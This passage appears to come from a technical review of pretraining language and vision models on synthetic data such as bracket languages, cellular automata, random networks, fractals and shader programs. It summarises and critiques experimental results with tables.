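On FLORES, a separate test set, however, reordering barely improved on mapping for Indonesian (12.2 against 12.1), and all the Burmese scores were below 3. In the translation experiments by Aji and colleagues, parent models trained to copy real English or Chinese sentences did raise the Burmese score. Copying can therefore prepare a network for translation, at least when the sentences are real, so the problem may have been the random strings rather than copying itself.

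He and colleagues also replaced words in two million German–English sentence pairs, giving each word its own nonsense string. This preserves word order, word frequencies and the correspondence between the two languages. With every word replaced, pretraining on these pairs usually beat starting from random weights. With 75% replaced, it came close to pretraining on the original text, but a quarter of the words were still real, so structure alone may not explain that result.

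### Matching tasks to skills

Jiang and colleagues ran a broader test, pairing many source tasks with many target skills to see whether the pairs that helped were the ones that made sense. They used very small Transformers, with two layers and vectors of 16 numbers for most of the tests. In the recall test, the network reads 30 markers, each followed by a value. It then reads one of the markers again and must give its value. With three pairs, the input might be *k 4 m 9 p 2 m*, and the answer is 9. The other tests are arithmetic and sorting ten numbers. In one of the arithmetic tests, reversed addition, the digits are written backwards so that the network can carry as it goes.

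The table shows average accuracy for some of the 13 sources, over ten seeds, or three for multiplication:

| Pretraining | Recall | Addition | Reversed addition | Multiplication | Sorting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.3 | 59.1 | 76.4 | 42.7 | 82.7 |
| 4-Dyck | 98.3 | 52.7 | 35.7 | 46.7 | 56.3 |
| 16-Dyck | 96.9 | 87.8 | 83.5 | 39.4 | 95.5 |
| 4-Shuffle Dyck | 7.3 | 54.5 | 87.8 | 41.8 | 61.0 |
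| Identity | 18.8 | 54.7 | 42.7 | 46.6 | 19.9 |
| Reverse | 33.3 | 46.1 | 46.8 | 54.4 | 16.7 |
| Set | 18.9 | 53.4 | 44.6 | 43.5 | 93.5 |
| Union (merge two lists without repeats) | 9.8 | 48.6 | 50.8 | 63.5 | 16.9 |
| Cellular automaton | 10.5 | 69.6 | 91.1 | – | 76.9 |

The large gains show that very different sources help with different skills. When Jiang and colleagues shuffled the tokens within the best source for each test, the gains over the baseline mostly disappeared, so those gains depended on token order. But in 31 of the 64 combinations they report, pretraining left the network worse than a random start. Accuracy also varied a lot between seeds in some cases, including the baseline for reversed addition.

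Some of the pairs make sense. To close a bracket in a Dyck string, a network has to find the one that is still open, which resembles finding a marker. But 4-Shuffle Dyck also requires keeping track of open brackets, and it didn't help recall at all. This seems to conflict with Hu and colleagues' finding that crossing brackets improved verbatim retrieval more than nested ones did, although their models were thousands of times larger. It's also unclear why brackets would improve sorting to over 95% while practice at reversing a list reduced it to 17%.

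Identity consists of retrieving earlier tokens, so it should have been good practice for recall, but pretraining on it gave only 18.8%. When Jiang and colleagues transferred only the attention layers and initialized the rest randomly, recall rose to 99.0%. The attention layers had therefore learned something useful for recall, and transferring the other layers had interfered with it. A low score after pretraining doesn't prove that the skill was missing, just as a high score doesn't prove that a skill with the same name was transferred.

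### Small doses before text, code and mathematics

Jiang and colleagues then used the simple tasks for pre-pretraining. They chose Set, Sort and Union, which had worked best in smaller trials, and trained larger models on one of these before ordinary data. In additive comparisons, about 2 million procedural tokens were enough to beat the baseline, equal to 0.3% of the web text, 0.2% of the code and 0.1% of the mathematics. They also measured how much ordinary data a model could do without and still match the baseline:

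| Target data | Weights | Ordinary tokens for baseline | Procedural tokens | Ordinary data needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web text (C4) | 124 million | 655 million | 2.1 million | 55% |
| Code | 124 million | 1 billion | 2.1 million | 67% |
| Informal mathematics | About 124 million | 1.6 billion | 10.4 million | 86% |
| Web text (C4) | 1.3 billion | 6.6 billion | 82 million | 66% |
| Code | 1.3 billion | 10.5 billion | 82 million | 75% |

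The savings at 1.3 billion weights matter because the model was trained on ten times as much text as in the smaller web-text run. With the amount of text held fixed, Union lowered the model's perplexity on C4 from 28.8 to 27.3 and raised its score on BLiMP, a test of grammatical judgment, from 73.2% to 75.5%. That change in perplexity is only a 1.6% reduction in loss, so a large saving in tokens comes from a small difference in loss, as in Hu and colleagues' experiments.

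The percentages should be treated with caution for three reasons. The baseline had no first phase, and Hu and colleagues had found that a first phase of ordinary web text gave two thirds of the benefit of brackets. The models also saw only five to eight tokens per weight in the web-text and code runs, so they were far from fully trained. Finally, the web-text runs started at the full learning rate instead of increasing to it gradually. A short procedural phase on any task might have protected the weights from that abrupt start.

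Getting better at the pretraining task did not always improve transfer. It did for Sort, but for Set and Union, transfer to web text was best at an intermediate stage and got worse as the network improved further on the task. This also fits poorly with a simple transfer of skill, in which a network that had mastered the task better should benefit more. Perhaps the network first learns a general operation and then specializes in details that are useless for text.

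#### Logical derivations and longer training

Longer training tests whether such gains last. In *Logic Before Language*, Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) trained models with 254 million weights on about 100 billion tokens of educational web text, or roughly 400 tokens per weight. Before that, they trained each pre-pretrained model on about 2.5 billion tokens of symbolic data.

Their own source consists of formal derivations built from 247 patterns of inference. The generator starts from a conclusion and works backwards. For *Q or P*, it might choose the premises *G implies Q*, *F implies P* and *G or F*, and then find further premises for each. The model receives the premises, the goal and the steps so far, and has to write the next step. This requires more than deleting duplicates does, because the model has to combine earlier formulas and keep track of which symbol stands for what.

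| First phase | Final perplexity | Average on 17 language tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.18 | 77.3% |
| Set, Sort and Union | 11.09 | 76.8% |
| Nested and crossing brackets | 11.07 | 80.3% |
| Formal derivations | 11.07 | 87.4% |

All three sources still lowered perplexity after 100 billion tokens, but only by about 1%, or 0.4% in loss. The differences were much larger on the 17 tasks, which cover string operations, word forms, reading comprehension and combinations of simpler tasks. Set, Sort and Union didn't help on these tasks, even though some involve manipulating strings. Formal derivations improved performance on word forms, even though logic has nothing like a plural or a past tense.

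That last gain would be good evidence for a general benefit that doesn't depend on matching skills, but the comparison has two weaknesses. Cheng and colleagues kept only the tasks on which at least one pre-pretrained model reached 80%, which would exclude any task that only the baseline learned. They also trained each model on the full 100 billion tokens only once. The models pre-pretrained on brackets and on derivations reached the same perplexity but differed by seven points on the tasks, and with one run of each, we can't tell how much of that difference would recur with another seed.

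## Data from cellular automata and other random generators

The artificial corpora described so far each followed a rule that a researcher chose, such as matching brackets or deleting duplicates. Researchers can also draw the rule at random, usually by giving a small program or neural network random settings, and train a model on its output. If such data prepare a model for natural text, the benefit can't come from a designer's knowledge of grammar, though researchers still decide which outputs to keep.

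### One row of cells

The simplest of these generators is the elementary cellular automaton, a row of cells that each hold 0 or 1. At every step, each cell takes a new value that depends only on its own value and those of its two neighbors. Three cells can hold eight combinations, so a rule is a list of eight answers, and there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. This is Rule 110:

| Left neighbor, cell, right neighbor | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
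|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New value | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The rule is named after its second line, which is 110 written in binary. In the row 0 0 1 0 1 1 0 0, with the two ends treated as neighbors, the third cell is a 1 between two 0s (010), so it stays 1. The fourth is a 0 between two 1s (101), so it becomes 1. Updating all eight cells at once gives 0 1 1 1 1 1 0 0, and the next two steps give 1 1 0 0 0 1 0 0 and 1 1 0 0 1 1 0 1.

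Stephen Wolfram sorted cellular automaton rules into four classes by what they do to a random starting row. Class I rules make it uniform, Class II rules produce simple repeating patterns, Class III rules produce patterns that look chaotic, and Class IV rules produce complex structures.

In *Intelligence at the Edge of Chaos*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2024) selected a set of cellular automaton rules and trained a separate GPT-2 model on data from each. Each model received up to 60 successive rows of 100 cells and predicted the row one or five steps ahead. The researchers then froze the model's layers and trained only new input and output layers on three tasks. Two were puzzles about shapes that change color, rotate or move, and the third was predicting moves in chess games.

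Models trained on more complex rules did better on all three tasks. On the puzzles, Class III and IV rules gave better results on average than the uniform and repeating ones, and Class IV rules gave the best results on chess. But some chaotic rules, including 105, 146 and 150, gave poor results on the harder puzzle and on chess. Zhang and colleagues conclude that there is a "sweet spot" of complexity at the edge of chaos. The phrase "edge of chaos" comes from an older debate about whether complex computation requires a system near the transition from order to chaos. Mitchell, Hraber and Crutchfield re-examined some of the evidence in *Revisiting the Edge of Chaos* (1993).

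The improvement with complexity is better supported than the decline, which depends on a few rules. The explanation for the decline, that chaotic rules are too random to predict, is also doubtful. Every rule is a table with eight entries, so the next row is always exactly predictable. Under Rule 150, a cell becomes 1 if an odd number of the three cells are 1, and Rule 105 does the opposite. When the cells are random, knowing two of the three gives no information about the cell's next value. Such rules are hard to learn by gradual training, so the models trained on them may have transferred badly because they never learned their rule well.

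Zhang and colleagues also found that models trained on more complex rules attended more to earlier rows (r = 0.66), although the latest row alone determines the next one. They conjecture that this unnecessarily complicated solution makes the models adaptable. They didn't test this by preventing a model from using earlier rows.

### Neural cellular automata

Lee and colleagues wanted far more variety than 256 rules can offer. Their automaton is a 12-by-12 grid with opposite edges joined, and each cell holds one of ten values. The rule is a tiny neural network with random weights. It takes the values in the 3-by-3 block centered on each cell and scores the ten possible new values, and the cell almost always takes the highest-scoring one. Each sequence gets new weights, which stay fixed throughout.

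To turn the grids into tokens, Lee and colleagues cut each one into 36 patches of 2 by 2 cells. Each cell has one of ten values, so there are 10,000 possible patches, each with its own token. A patch with the values 3, 0, 7 and 1 gets the number 3 + 0×10 + 7×100 + 1×1,000 = 1,703. With a start and an end marker, a grid takes 38 tokens, so a sequence of 2,048 tokens covers about 54 steps.

A patch depends on the 4-by-4 block of cells around it in the previous grid, and this block touches nine patches. Except near the edges of the grid, the tokens for these patches are between 31 and 45 positions back. A model can therefore learn once where to look. But each sequence has its own rule, so the model has to work out from the earlier grids how to use those tokens.

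Many random rules freeze into a still picture, while others produce something like television static. Lee and colleagues sorted the sequences by how much gzip compresses them. Gzip replaces repeated strings with references to earlier copies, and if it shrinks 1,000 bytes to 300, the compression ratio is 30%. For their main corpus, they kept only sequences with a ratio above 50%, which removed the most orderly ones.

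#### Results on text, mathematics and code

They trained Transformers with 1.6 billion weights on 164 million automaton tokens, replaced the embeddings and output layer, and continued with ordinary data. The control models spent the first phase on the same number of tokens from another source. These are the final perplexities, averaged over four seeds:

| First phase | Web text | Mathematics | Code |
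|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.66 | 8.11 | 1.92 |
| Cellular automata | 13.82 | 7.70 | 1.84 |
| *k*-Dyck | 14.36 | 7.91 | 1.85 |
| Web text (C4) | 14.69 | 8.14 | 1.89 |
| Educational web text | 14.66 | 8.16 | 1.89 |

Automata improved perplexity by 5.7% on web text, 5.1% on mathematics and 4.2% on code. The loss fell by 2.2% on web text, 2.5% on mathematics and 6.5% on code, where the percentage is larger because the loss was only 0.65. The code result is the least certain because brackets did nearly as well and the baseline varied by 0.04 between seeds. The models in this table were far from fully trained, with 2.5 to 8 tokens per weight.

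A larger model, with 3 billion weights, was trained on 98 billion tokens of educational web text. Automaton data improved its perplexity by about 6%, and it reached the baseline's final perplexity 1.6 times as fast, counting the automaton tokens. The improvement on that corpus was 4% at 1.6 billion weights. On the other web corpus, however, the gain shrank from 8.6% at 400 million weights to 5.8% at 3 billion, so it isn't clear that larger models benefit more.

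The most surprising result is that automata beat natural text as a first phase, even when the text control had ten times as many tokens and kept its trained embeddings. But a first phase of web text had practically no effect on later training on web text here, while in Hu and colleagues' experiments it produced two thirds of the gain from brackets. One possible reason is that the optimizer and learning-rate schedule were restarted between phases, which Stern and colleagues found harmful to this kind of control. In their reproduction, a different embedding initialization also closed the gap between automata and no first phase, which casts doubt on the baseline without a first phase too.

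Gains on benchmarks were modest. With 32 attempts per problem, models trained on automata data solved 37.9% of the elementary math word problems in GSM8K, compared with 36.6% for models trained without it. On a subset of BigBench, success within four attempts rose from 25.9% to 36.5%, but success on a single attempt fell slightly, from 15.4% to 15.0%. Some of these tasks are multiple-choice, so a model could gain from extra attempts merely by varying its answers more.

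#### Matching the complexity of the target

Lee and colleagues then trained models on automata from four ranges of gzip ratio. The range above 50% helped most on web text, and the range from 30% to 40% helped most on code. The targets have similar ratios, about 60% to 70% for web text and mathematics and 32% for code. Lee and colleagues conclude that synthetic data should match the target's complexity, and that more complex automata work better for mathematics, as they do for web text.

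This idea is useful, but the evidence for it is thin. With only four ranges, the two best could easily match the targets by chance. A gzip ratio also depends on how the data are encoded as bytes, so code and automata with the same 32% ratio don't necessarily have the same amount of structure.

Lee and colleagues also varied the number of values each cell could take. Automata with 10 or 15 values tend to produce less compressible data than those with two, but their benefit leveled off as the researchers added tokens, while the two-valued automata kept improving the model. More complex data therefore did not always work better for web text. The researchers suggest that the smaller set of rules contains a higher proportion of useful ones. If so, the gzip ratio measures only part of what makes an automaton good training data.

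### Random recurrent networks and noisy text

*Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data* (Guo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) used 1,000 small recurrent networks with fixed random weights, instead of cellular automata, to generate data. Each network has a memory of 64 numbers, updates it after every token, and draws the next token from probabilities that depend on it. The output looks like noise, but each sequence has the statistical patterns of the single network that generated it.

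They trained a 160-million-weight model on these sequences for 500 steps and then on web text, where random tokens replaced a given share of the training sequences. They measured the final loss on clean text. As controls, they made imitations of the recurrent data that preserved only the frequencies of single tokens, pairs or triples. The table shows how much each source lowered the loss:

| First phase | No noise | 10% noise | 30% noise | 50% noise |
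|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent networks | 0.026 | 0.029 | 0.036 | 0.052 |
| Single-token imitation | 0.006 | 0.006 | 0.008 | 0.014 |
| Pair imitation | −0.002 | 0.002 | −0.011 | −0.001 |
| Triple imitation | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.004 | 0.005 |

In models with a billion parameters, recurrent data lowered the loss by 0.10 to 0.15. With 15% noise, such a model matched the baseline's final loss using 49% fewer text tokens, or about 45% fewer tokens if the 65 million synthetic tokens are included.

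The gain grows with the noise, which Guo and colleagues interpret as robustness. However, replacing half the sequences with noise also halves the amount of real text, and a head start helps a model more when it has learned less. A comparison with a model trained on half as much clean text would show how much of the growth is due to noise. Attention patterns give some independent support for the robustness interpretation. During noisy training, models without the first phase increasingly used corrupted tokens to predict other corrupted tokens, while models with it did so less. At the beginning of text training, however, the models with the first phase attended to corrupted tokens more than those without it.

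Some of the benefit seems to involve distant context. On LAMBADA, where a model predicts the last word of a passage and usually needs the whole passage, recurrent data lowered the billion-weight model's perplexity from 113.7 to 76.5 without noise. This is a 0.40 drop in loss, several times the drop on ordinary text. *k*-Shuffle Dyck also reached 84.6, so the benefit isn't specific to random generators, but it fits the view that these sources train a model to use earlier tokens.

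#### Why many generators help

Guo and colleagues found little benefit from training on data from one or ten recurrent networks, but a clear one from 100 or more. They suggest that a model trained on too few generators learns features peculiar to those generators. Another possible explanation is that a model can memorize a few generators, but with many it has to infer from the context which one produced the sequence. Lee's automata also require this, since each sequence has its own rule. This could also explain why the imitations failed, because using a single set of frequencies for the whole corpus erases the differences between generators. The imitations' failure therefore doesn't prove Guo and colleagues' conclusion that long-range dependencies are responsible for the benefit.

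Size had the opposite effect. Generators that held 16 to 64 numbers in memory worked best, and those that held 512 or more had almost no effect. Guo and colleagues' explanation is that the model must be able to learn the patterns. This resembles Zhang's sweet spot but doesn't rest on a comparison of individual rules.

### Why random computation might teach something general

#### A mixture of programs

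*Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (Bloem, 2025) gives a mathematical reason to expect transfer from random programs. The argument starts with the old thought experiment in which a monkey at a typewriter eventually types the works of Shakespeare. A monkey at a computer would produce them much sooner, because it only has to type a program that prints them. Passing random input through a random program therefore makes structured output far more likely.

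Let *C* be a set of programs that receive random bits. Drawing a program *c* with probability *p*(*c*) and running it gives an output *x* with probability

$$m_C(x) = \sum_{c \in C} p(c)\,p_c(x) \;\geq\; p(c)\,p_c(x) \quad \text{for every } c \text{ in } C,$$

where *p_c*(*x*) is the probability that program *c* outputs *x*. The inequality holds because the right-hand side is one of the terms in the sum. Taking logarithms turns it into a statement about prediction:

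$$-\log_2 m_C(x) \;\leq\; -\log_2 p_c(x) + \log_2 \frac{1}{p(c)}$$

If *C* contains 1,024 equally likely programs and one of them produced the text, a model that predicts according to *m_C* needs at most 10 more bits to encode the text than someone who knows which program it was. This limit is the same for any length of text, so the extra bits per character approach zero as the text gets longer.

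For a network pretrained on random programs, this guarantee requires that the target data come from a program in *C* and that the network has learned *m_C* accurately. The text must also be long enough to make the penalty negligible, which is a problem for natural language. A program that writes English has to contain a vocabulary and a grammar, so the chance of drawing it at random is tiny and the penalty is very large. Bloem's models have a context of 512 characters, which uniform guessing among 256 symbols would encode in 4,096 bits. If the penalty exceeds 4,096 bits, the guarantee is weaker than the one uniform guessing provides. The theorem makes transfer plausible, but we can't use it to predict how much random programs help with English.

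Bloem also proves that feeding the output of one random program into another can make the data richer. The new data still covers everything the earlier stage could produce, as long as *C* includes a program that copies its input. With random LSTMs as the programs, repeated passes can simulate longer and longer runs of a universal computer, but the penalty in the guarantee grows with each pass.

Bloem trained Transformers on about 20 million sequences from random LSTMs, then tested them on other data without further training. On Wikipedia, a German book and program code, the Transformers predicted characters better than a simple model based on the frequencies of short strings in the context, and larger Transformers did better than smaller ones. On most of the toy datasets, they did worse than the simple model. When Bloem continued training on Wikipedia or the code of the Linux kernel, the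 pretrained model learned faster than one that started from random weights, but both reached about the same loss.

#### Structure that a limited observer can learn

A standard result in information theory, that processing data can't increase the information in them, seems to rule out this kind of benefit. In Lee's automata, for example, a few hundred random weights and a random first grid determine almost everything in a sequence, so an observer with unlimited computing power would find little information in it.

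Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, resolve this by limiting the observer. Among all the models that can run within a time limit *T*, they look for the one that gives the shortest total description of the data *X*:

$$P^* = \arg\min_{P \text{ within time } T} \Big( |P| + \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 P(X)\big] \Big)$$

The first term is the length of the model in bits, and the second is the average number of bits needed to encode the data with it. Epiplexity is the first term for the best model, |*P**|, and measures the structure that an observer can learn. The second term measures what remains unpredictable. Random tokens have high unpredictability but almost no epiplexity, and endlessly repeated text has little of either.

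The area between a model's loss curve and its final loss is a rough estimate of how much the model learns from the data. If the loss falls steadily from 3 bits per token to 2 over a million tokens and then stays level, the area is half a million bits. If the tokens are independent and equally likely, the model soon has nothing left to learn, so the area is close to zero. A gzip ratio, by contrast, is highest for pure noise. The lack of anything to learn from noise is one reason to expect transfer to peak before the data become completely incompressible.

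Epiplexity depends on the observer's time limit and, in practice, on the network and training method used to produce the loss curve. Finzi and colleagues stress that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee transfer, because a model can learn a lot of structure that is irrelevant to the target.

Lee and colleagues use this theory to explain their results. In automata such as the Game of Life, simple rules produce moving shapes, and an observer who can't simulate every step has to learn how those shapes behave. But their model receives every grid in the sequence and only has to predict the next one, which is easy to compute once it has inferred the rule. Inferring the rule is most of the difficulty, so their results support the part of their explanation about rule inference better than the part about emergent shapes.

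#### Training without any natural data

If most random programs produce useless output, a system could learn which ones to run. In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) train two Transformers from random weights. The generator writes programs in a minimal programming language, and the learner predicts the bytes they output. The generator earns a reward when training on an output would move the learner's weights along the line of their recent change. Patterns the learner has already mastered should earn little, and so should noise.

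Within 512 rounds, the generator found programs for the Fibonacci numbers and for sequences such as 1, 3, 9, 27, 81. The researchers found neither among 164 million programs drawn at random. The learner also got steadily better at predicting text, images, speech and music, none of which it had trained on.

To explain this, Cowsik and colleagues divide what a model learns from data into two parts. *Contingent* information consists of facts about a particular domain, such as the vocabulary of English. *Universal* structure consists of regularities that many domains share, such as copying and recursion. They treat the loss of a model with *N* weights as a sum of four terms:

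$$\text{loss} = \ell_0 + a\,N^{-p} + b\,D_c^{-q} + k\,D_u^{-r}$$

Here *D_c* and *D_u* are the effective amounts of contingent and universal data, ℓ₀ is a floor, and the other symbols are positive constants. Self-play leaves *D_c* unchanged, so more training can shrink only the last term. If *D_u* grows as a power of training time, the improvement in this term also follows a power law, and the reported measurements fit such a curve.

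The equation assumes that the two kinds of data contribute separately, and nobody has measured either quantity on its own. The growth of *D_u* is also an assumption. The results are therefore compatible with the split between universal and contingent structure but don't test it. Because the curves are about as steep as those of models trained on natural data, Cowsik and colleagues suggest that universal structure may account for an important part of what models learn from ordinary pretraining.

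Random programs without a trained generator improved the learner much more slowly, so access to every possible computation isn't enough. Data from random grammars, which have phrases within phrases, did better than self-play on text and code but worse on images, music and speech. For text, then, some resemblance to language helped more than generality.

The experiment also tests epiplexity. Data from later versions of the generator had more of it, and new models trained on those data predicted text, audio and images better. This result is encouraging, but it comes only from versions of one generator.

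All these models had fewer than 25 million weights, and the researchers used some natural data to choose the training settings. They also tested the learner without training it on natural text. It could have improved by learning to copy and to track which bytes are common, skills a model may learn quickly in ordinary pretraining anyway. So a good score on this test doesn't mean that self-play would improve a language model trained on plenty of text.

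### When independent random tokens help

None of these theories easily explains the results of one experiment on robot control. In offline reinforcement learning, a system learns to act only from recordings of earlier behavior. Decision Transformer, one such system, predicts the next action from the preceding states and actions and the reward it should still collect. Earlier researchers had found that pretraining it on Wikipedia improved its control of simulated robots, and they suspected that something about language was responsible.

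Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Pre-training with Synthetic Data Helps Offline Reinforcement Learning*, replaced Wikipedia with a Markov chain, a generator in which each token depends only on the one before it. Theirs had 100 tokens and random transition probabilities. They also tried longer chains and completely independent tokens. The average scores over 12 datasets, with 20 seeds each, were:

| Pretraining | Average score |
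|---|---|
| None | 67.7 |
| Wikipedia | 69.9 |
| Independent random tokens | 71.3 |
| Each token depends on the last five | 71.8 |
| Each token depends on the last two | 73.0 |
| Each token depends on the last one | 73.6 |

Pretraining for 1,000 updates on the simplest chain matched 80,000 updates on Wikipedia (70.5 against 69.9). Longer dependencies didn't help, and even independent tokens did slightly better than Wikipedia. Independent tokens contain nothing to retrieve and no hidden rule to infer, and their epiplexity is close to zero. Wang and colleagues suspect that pretraining simply made the later optimization smoother.

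The same pattern appeared in a different learning method that uses ordinary layers without attention, so the effect doesn't depend on attention either. Pretraining on a random decision process raised this method's average score from 78.0 to 84.9, and pretraining on independent data raised it to 83.7.

About three quarters of Decision Transformer's gain from first training on independent tokens came from two of the 12 datasets, both for the same one-legged robot. On five others, the score fell slightly. The gain may also be specific to this kind of task. In language models, Guo and colleagues found that first training on independent tokens barely changed the loss, and Hu and colleagues found that it increased the loss. A Decision Transformer with random weights may train so badly on some robots that almost any earlier training helps.

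## Noise, fractals and symbol strings for vision models

Images allow a more direct test of whether source data has to resemble the target. Researchers have measured many statistical properties of photographs, such as their colors and the sharpness of their edges, so they can write generators that copy some of these properties but not others.

Most experiments use either a convolutional network or a Vision Transformer. A convolutional network, such as ResNet-50, slides small filters across the image, layer after layer. A Vision Transformer cuts the image into square patches, turns each patch into a vector with a linear map called the patch embedding, and processes the vectors the way a language model processes tokens.

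There are also two common ways to pretrain without photographs. In classification, the generator's settings define a category, and the network learns which settings produced an image, so nobody has to label anything. Contrastive learning doesn't need categories. A program crops and recolors one image in two ways, and the network learns to give the two views similar vectors *z* and *z′*. The usual loss is

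$$-\ln \frac{\exp(z \cdot z'/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(z \cdot z_j/\tau)},$$

where the sum covers *z′* and the vectors of many other images, and τ is a constant. The loss is low when *z* is much closer to *z′* than to the rest.

Researchers measure transfer either by fine-tuning all the weights on photographs or by linear evaluation, which freezes the network and trains only a linear classifier on its output. Artificial images look much better as pretraining data under fine-tuning than under linear evaluation.

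### Fractals as categories

Kataoka, Okayasu and colleagues (2021), in *Pre-training without Natural Images*, chose fractals because many natural objects have a fractal geometry. Their generator is an iterated function system, a set of two to eight maps of the plane with six parameters each:

$$w_i(x) = \begin{bmatrix} a_i & b_i \\ c_i & d_i \end{bmatrix} x + \begin{bmatrix} e_i \\ f_i \end{bmatrix}$$

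The program starts at the point (0, 0), applies one of the maps at random, draws a dot at the new point, and repeats this from there many thousands of times. For example, if each of three maps moves a point halfway toward a different corner of a triangle, the dots form a triangle with triangular holes at every scale.

Each category has its own random parameters between −1 and 1. To get 1,000 images per category, Kataoka and colleagues changed single parameters slightly, flipped the images and varied the small patches they used as dots. They trained ResNet-50 to classify the fractals and then fine-tuned it. These are some of its accuracies (Omniglot is a set of handwritten characters):

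| Pretraining | CIFAR-100 | Places | Omniglot | ImageNet-1k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.7 | 49.9 | 1.1 | 76.1 |
| Fractals, 1,000 categories | 75.7 | 49.5 | 20.9 | 70.3 |
| Fractals, 10,000 categories | 77.3 | 50.8 | 29.2 | 71.5 |
| Photographs of places | 76.9 | – | 10.5 | 71.4 |
| ImageNet-1k photographs | 84.6 | 50.3 | 17.5 | – |

Pretraining on fractals helped a great deal on the small datasets but lowered accuracy by about five points on ImageNet-1k, which has 1.28 million photographs. Pretraining on photographs of places lowered it just as much, so the fine-tuning settings may be part of the cause.

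It's unclear how much the natural geometry of fractals contributed. Pretrained on Perlin noise, a cloudy pattern from computer graphics, ResNet-50 reached 71.1% on CIFAR-100, a gain about 70% as large as the one from fractals. The number of categories mattered more than the number of images in each. Increasing the categories from 16 to 1,000 added 16 points on CIFAR-100, while the same increase in images per category added about nine.

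Little of the network worked on photographs without further training. It reached 72.0% on CIFAR-100 with the first two of its five stages frozen, but only 24.7% with all five frozen, far below a network trained from random weights.

### Noise with the statistics of photographs

Baradad, Wulff and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to See by Looking at Noise*, compared a wider range of generators, using contrastive learning and linear evaluation. Several of them start from the spectrum of natural images. An image is a sum of waves, from broad gradients to fine grain. In photographs, the amplitude of a wave with spatial frequency *f* is roughly proportional to 1/*f*^α, with α close to 1, so a wave twice as fine is about half as strong. In plain random noise, all waves are equally strong on average. The spectrum generator makes noise in which the amplitude is proportional to

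$$\frac{1}{|f_x|^a + |f_y|^b},$$

where *f_x* and *f_y* are the horizontal and vertical frequencies, and *a* and *b* are random numbers between 0.5 and 3.5.

Further versions add colors in uneven proportions and a more natural distribution of local contrast. In photographs, neighboring points mostly have similar brightness but differ sharply at edges. The generator imitates this by drawing contrast values *c* with probability proportional to exp(−(|*c*|/*s*)^β), where *s* sets their scale and β is between 0.4 and 0.8. A normal distribution has β = 2, and a lower β produces more values near zero and more extreme values.

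The "dead leaves" generator drops circles, triangles and rectangles at random positions until they cover the canvas. Their sizes follow an exponential distribution, so small shapes are more common than large ones. The overlaps create edges and hidden objects, and the images have roughly the same spectrum as photographs.

The last main family uses StyleGAN, a network normally trained to generate realistic pictures. Baradad and colleagues used it untrained, with random weights. In their best version, they replaced its filters with random wavelets, which detect contrast in a particular direction, and this gave the images visible lines and streaks.

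They trained ResNet-50 on 1.3 million images from each source. The linear-evaluation accuracies on ImageNet-1k were:

| Images used for pretraining | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 4.4 |
| Dead leaves | 20.0 |
| Fractals | 23.9 |
| Noise with natural spectrum, colors and contrast | 35.3 |
| Untrained StyleGAN | 38.1 |
| Mixture of four generators | 40.1 |
| Photographs of places | 55.6 |
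| ImageNet-1k photographs | 67.5 |

In a smaller experiment on 100 ImageNet categories, an untrained network scored 21%. Pretraining on noise with a natural spectrum raised this to 31%, adding colors raised it to 37%, and adding natural contrast raised it to 40%. Pretraining on photographs of places gave 55%, so the three simple statistics produced a little over half of the gain from those photographs.

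#### Diversity and realism

Baradad and colleagues measured realism by precision, the share of artificial images that resemble some real image, and diversity by recall, the share of real images that resemble some artificial one. Across their datasets, accuracy rose with recall (r = 0.83) and fell with precision (r = −0.67). Rendered scenes of simple solids, for example, look realistic but cover very little of what photographs contain.

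Realistic images did worse mainly because they were less varied. Among datasets with similar recall, precision had a weak positive correlation with accuracy (r = 0.22), so realism itself wasn't harmful. The correlations come from about 20 datasets, many of them made by variants of one generator, and the measures rely on a network trained on photographs. These results support diversity as a goal but don't show that realism is worthless. The best mixture in the table is 15 points behind photographs of places, so those photographs must contain something useful that the generated images lack.

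### Thousands of small programs

Each of these generators took expert knowledge to design. In *Procedural Image Programs for Representation Learning*, Baradad, Chen and colleagues (2022) instead collected about 21,000 shaders from the internet. A shader is a short program that computes the color of every pixel, and changing its time setting produces new images.

Pretraining on unmixed shader images gave 30.3% accuracy in linear evaluation on ImageNet-1k, less than pretraining on images from the untrained StyleGAN. The researchers suspected that the network was distinguishing shaders by shortcuts such as background color. When they averaged six images from different shaders into one, accuracy rose to 44.8%, which closed 38% of the gap between StyleGAN images and photographs of places.

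The number of shader programs mattered more than the number of images. With the total fixed at 100,000 images, accuracy grew with the logarithm of the number of shaders and was still rising at 21,000 shaders. Generating new images from the same shaders for each of 200 passes raised accuracy only from 44.8% to 45.2%. Using many different generators had also helped language models whose source data came from random recurrent networks.

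Among single shaders, those whose images varied more from one region to another tended to transfer better (r = 0.46). The advantage of photographs depended on the target. On medical and satellite images, models pretrained on shaders scored 84.1% and those pretrained on photographs of places scored 84.2%, compared with 54.3% for models with random weights.

### How few images are enough

Fine-tuning experiments seem to support the opposite conclusion. *Can Vision Transformers Learn without Natural Images?* (2021) extended fractal pretraining to Vision Transformers. *Pre-training Vision Transformers with Very Limited Synthesized Images* (2023) later found that most of the images in each fractal category were redundant and kept just one per category.

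Nakamura, Tadokoro and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Backwards*, went down to a single fractal. They made 1,000 copies of it, added a small random number between −Δ/2 and Δ/2 to each parameter in each copy, and trained a small Vision Transformer to tell the copies apart. People can't distinguish most of them. After fine-tuning on CIFAR-100, the results were:

| Pretraining | Accuracy |
|---|---|
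| None | 64.2 |
| 1 million fractal images | 81.6 |
| 1,000 fractal images | 84.0 |
| One fractal, Δ = 0.001 | 1.2 |
| One fractal, Δ = 0.01 | 19.9 |
| One fractal, Δ = 0.1 | 84.2 |
| One fractal, Δ = 1 | 82.6 |
| ImageNet-1k photographs | 85.5 |

A larger Vision Transformer pretrained on 21,000 perturbed copies of one fractal reached 82.1% accuracy on ImageNet-1k. Accuracy was 81.8% after pretraining on 14 million photographs and 79.8% without pretraining.

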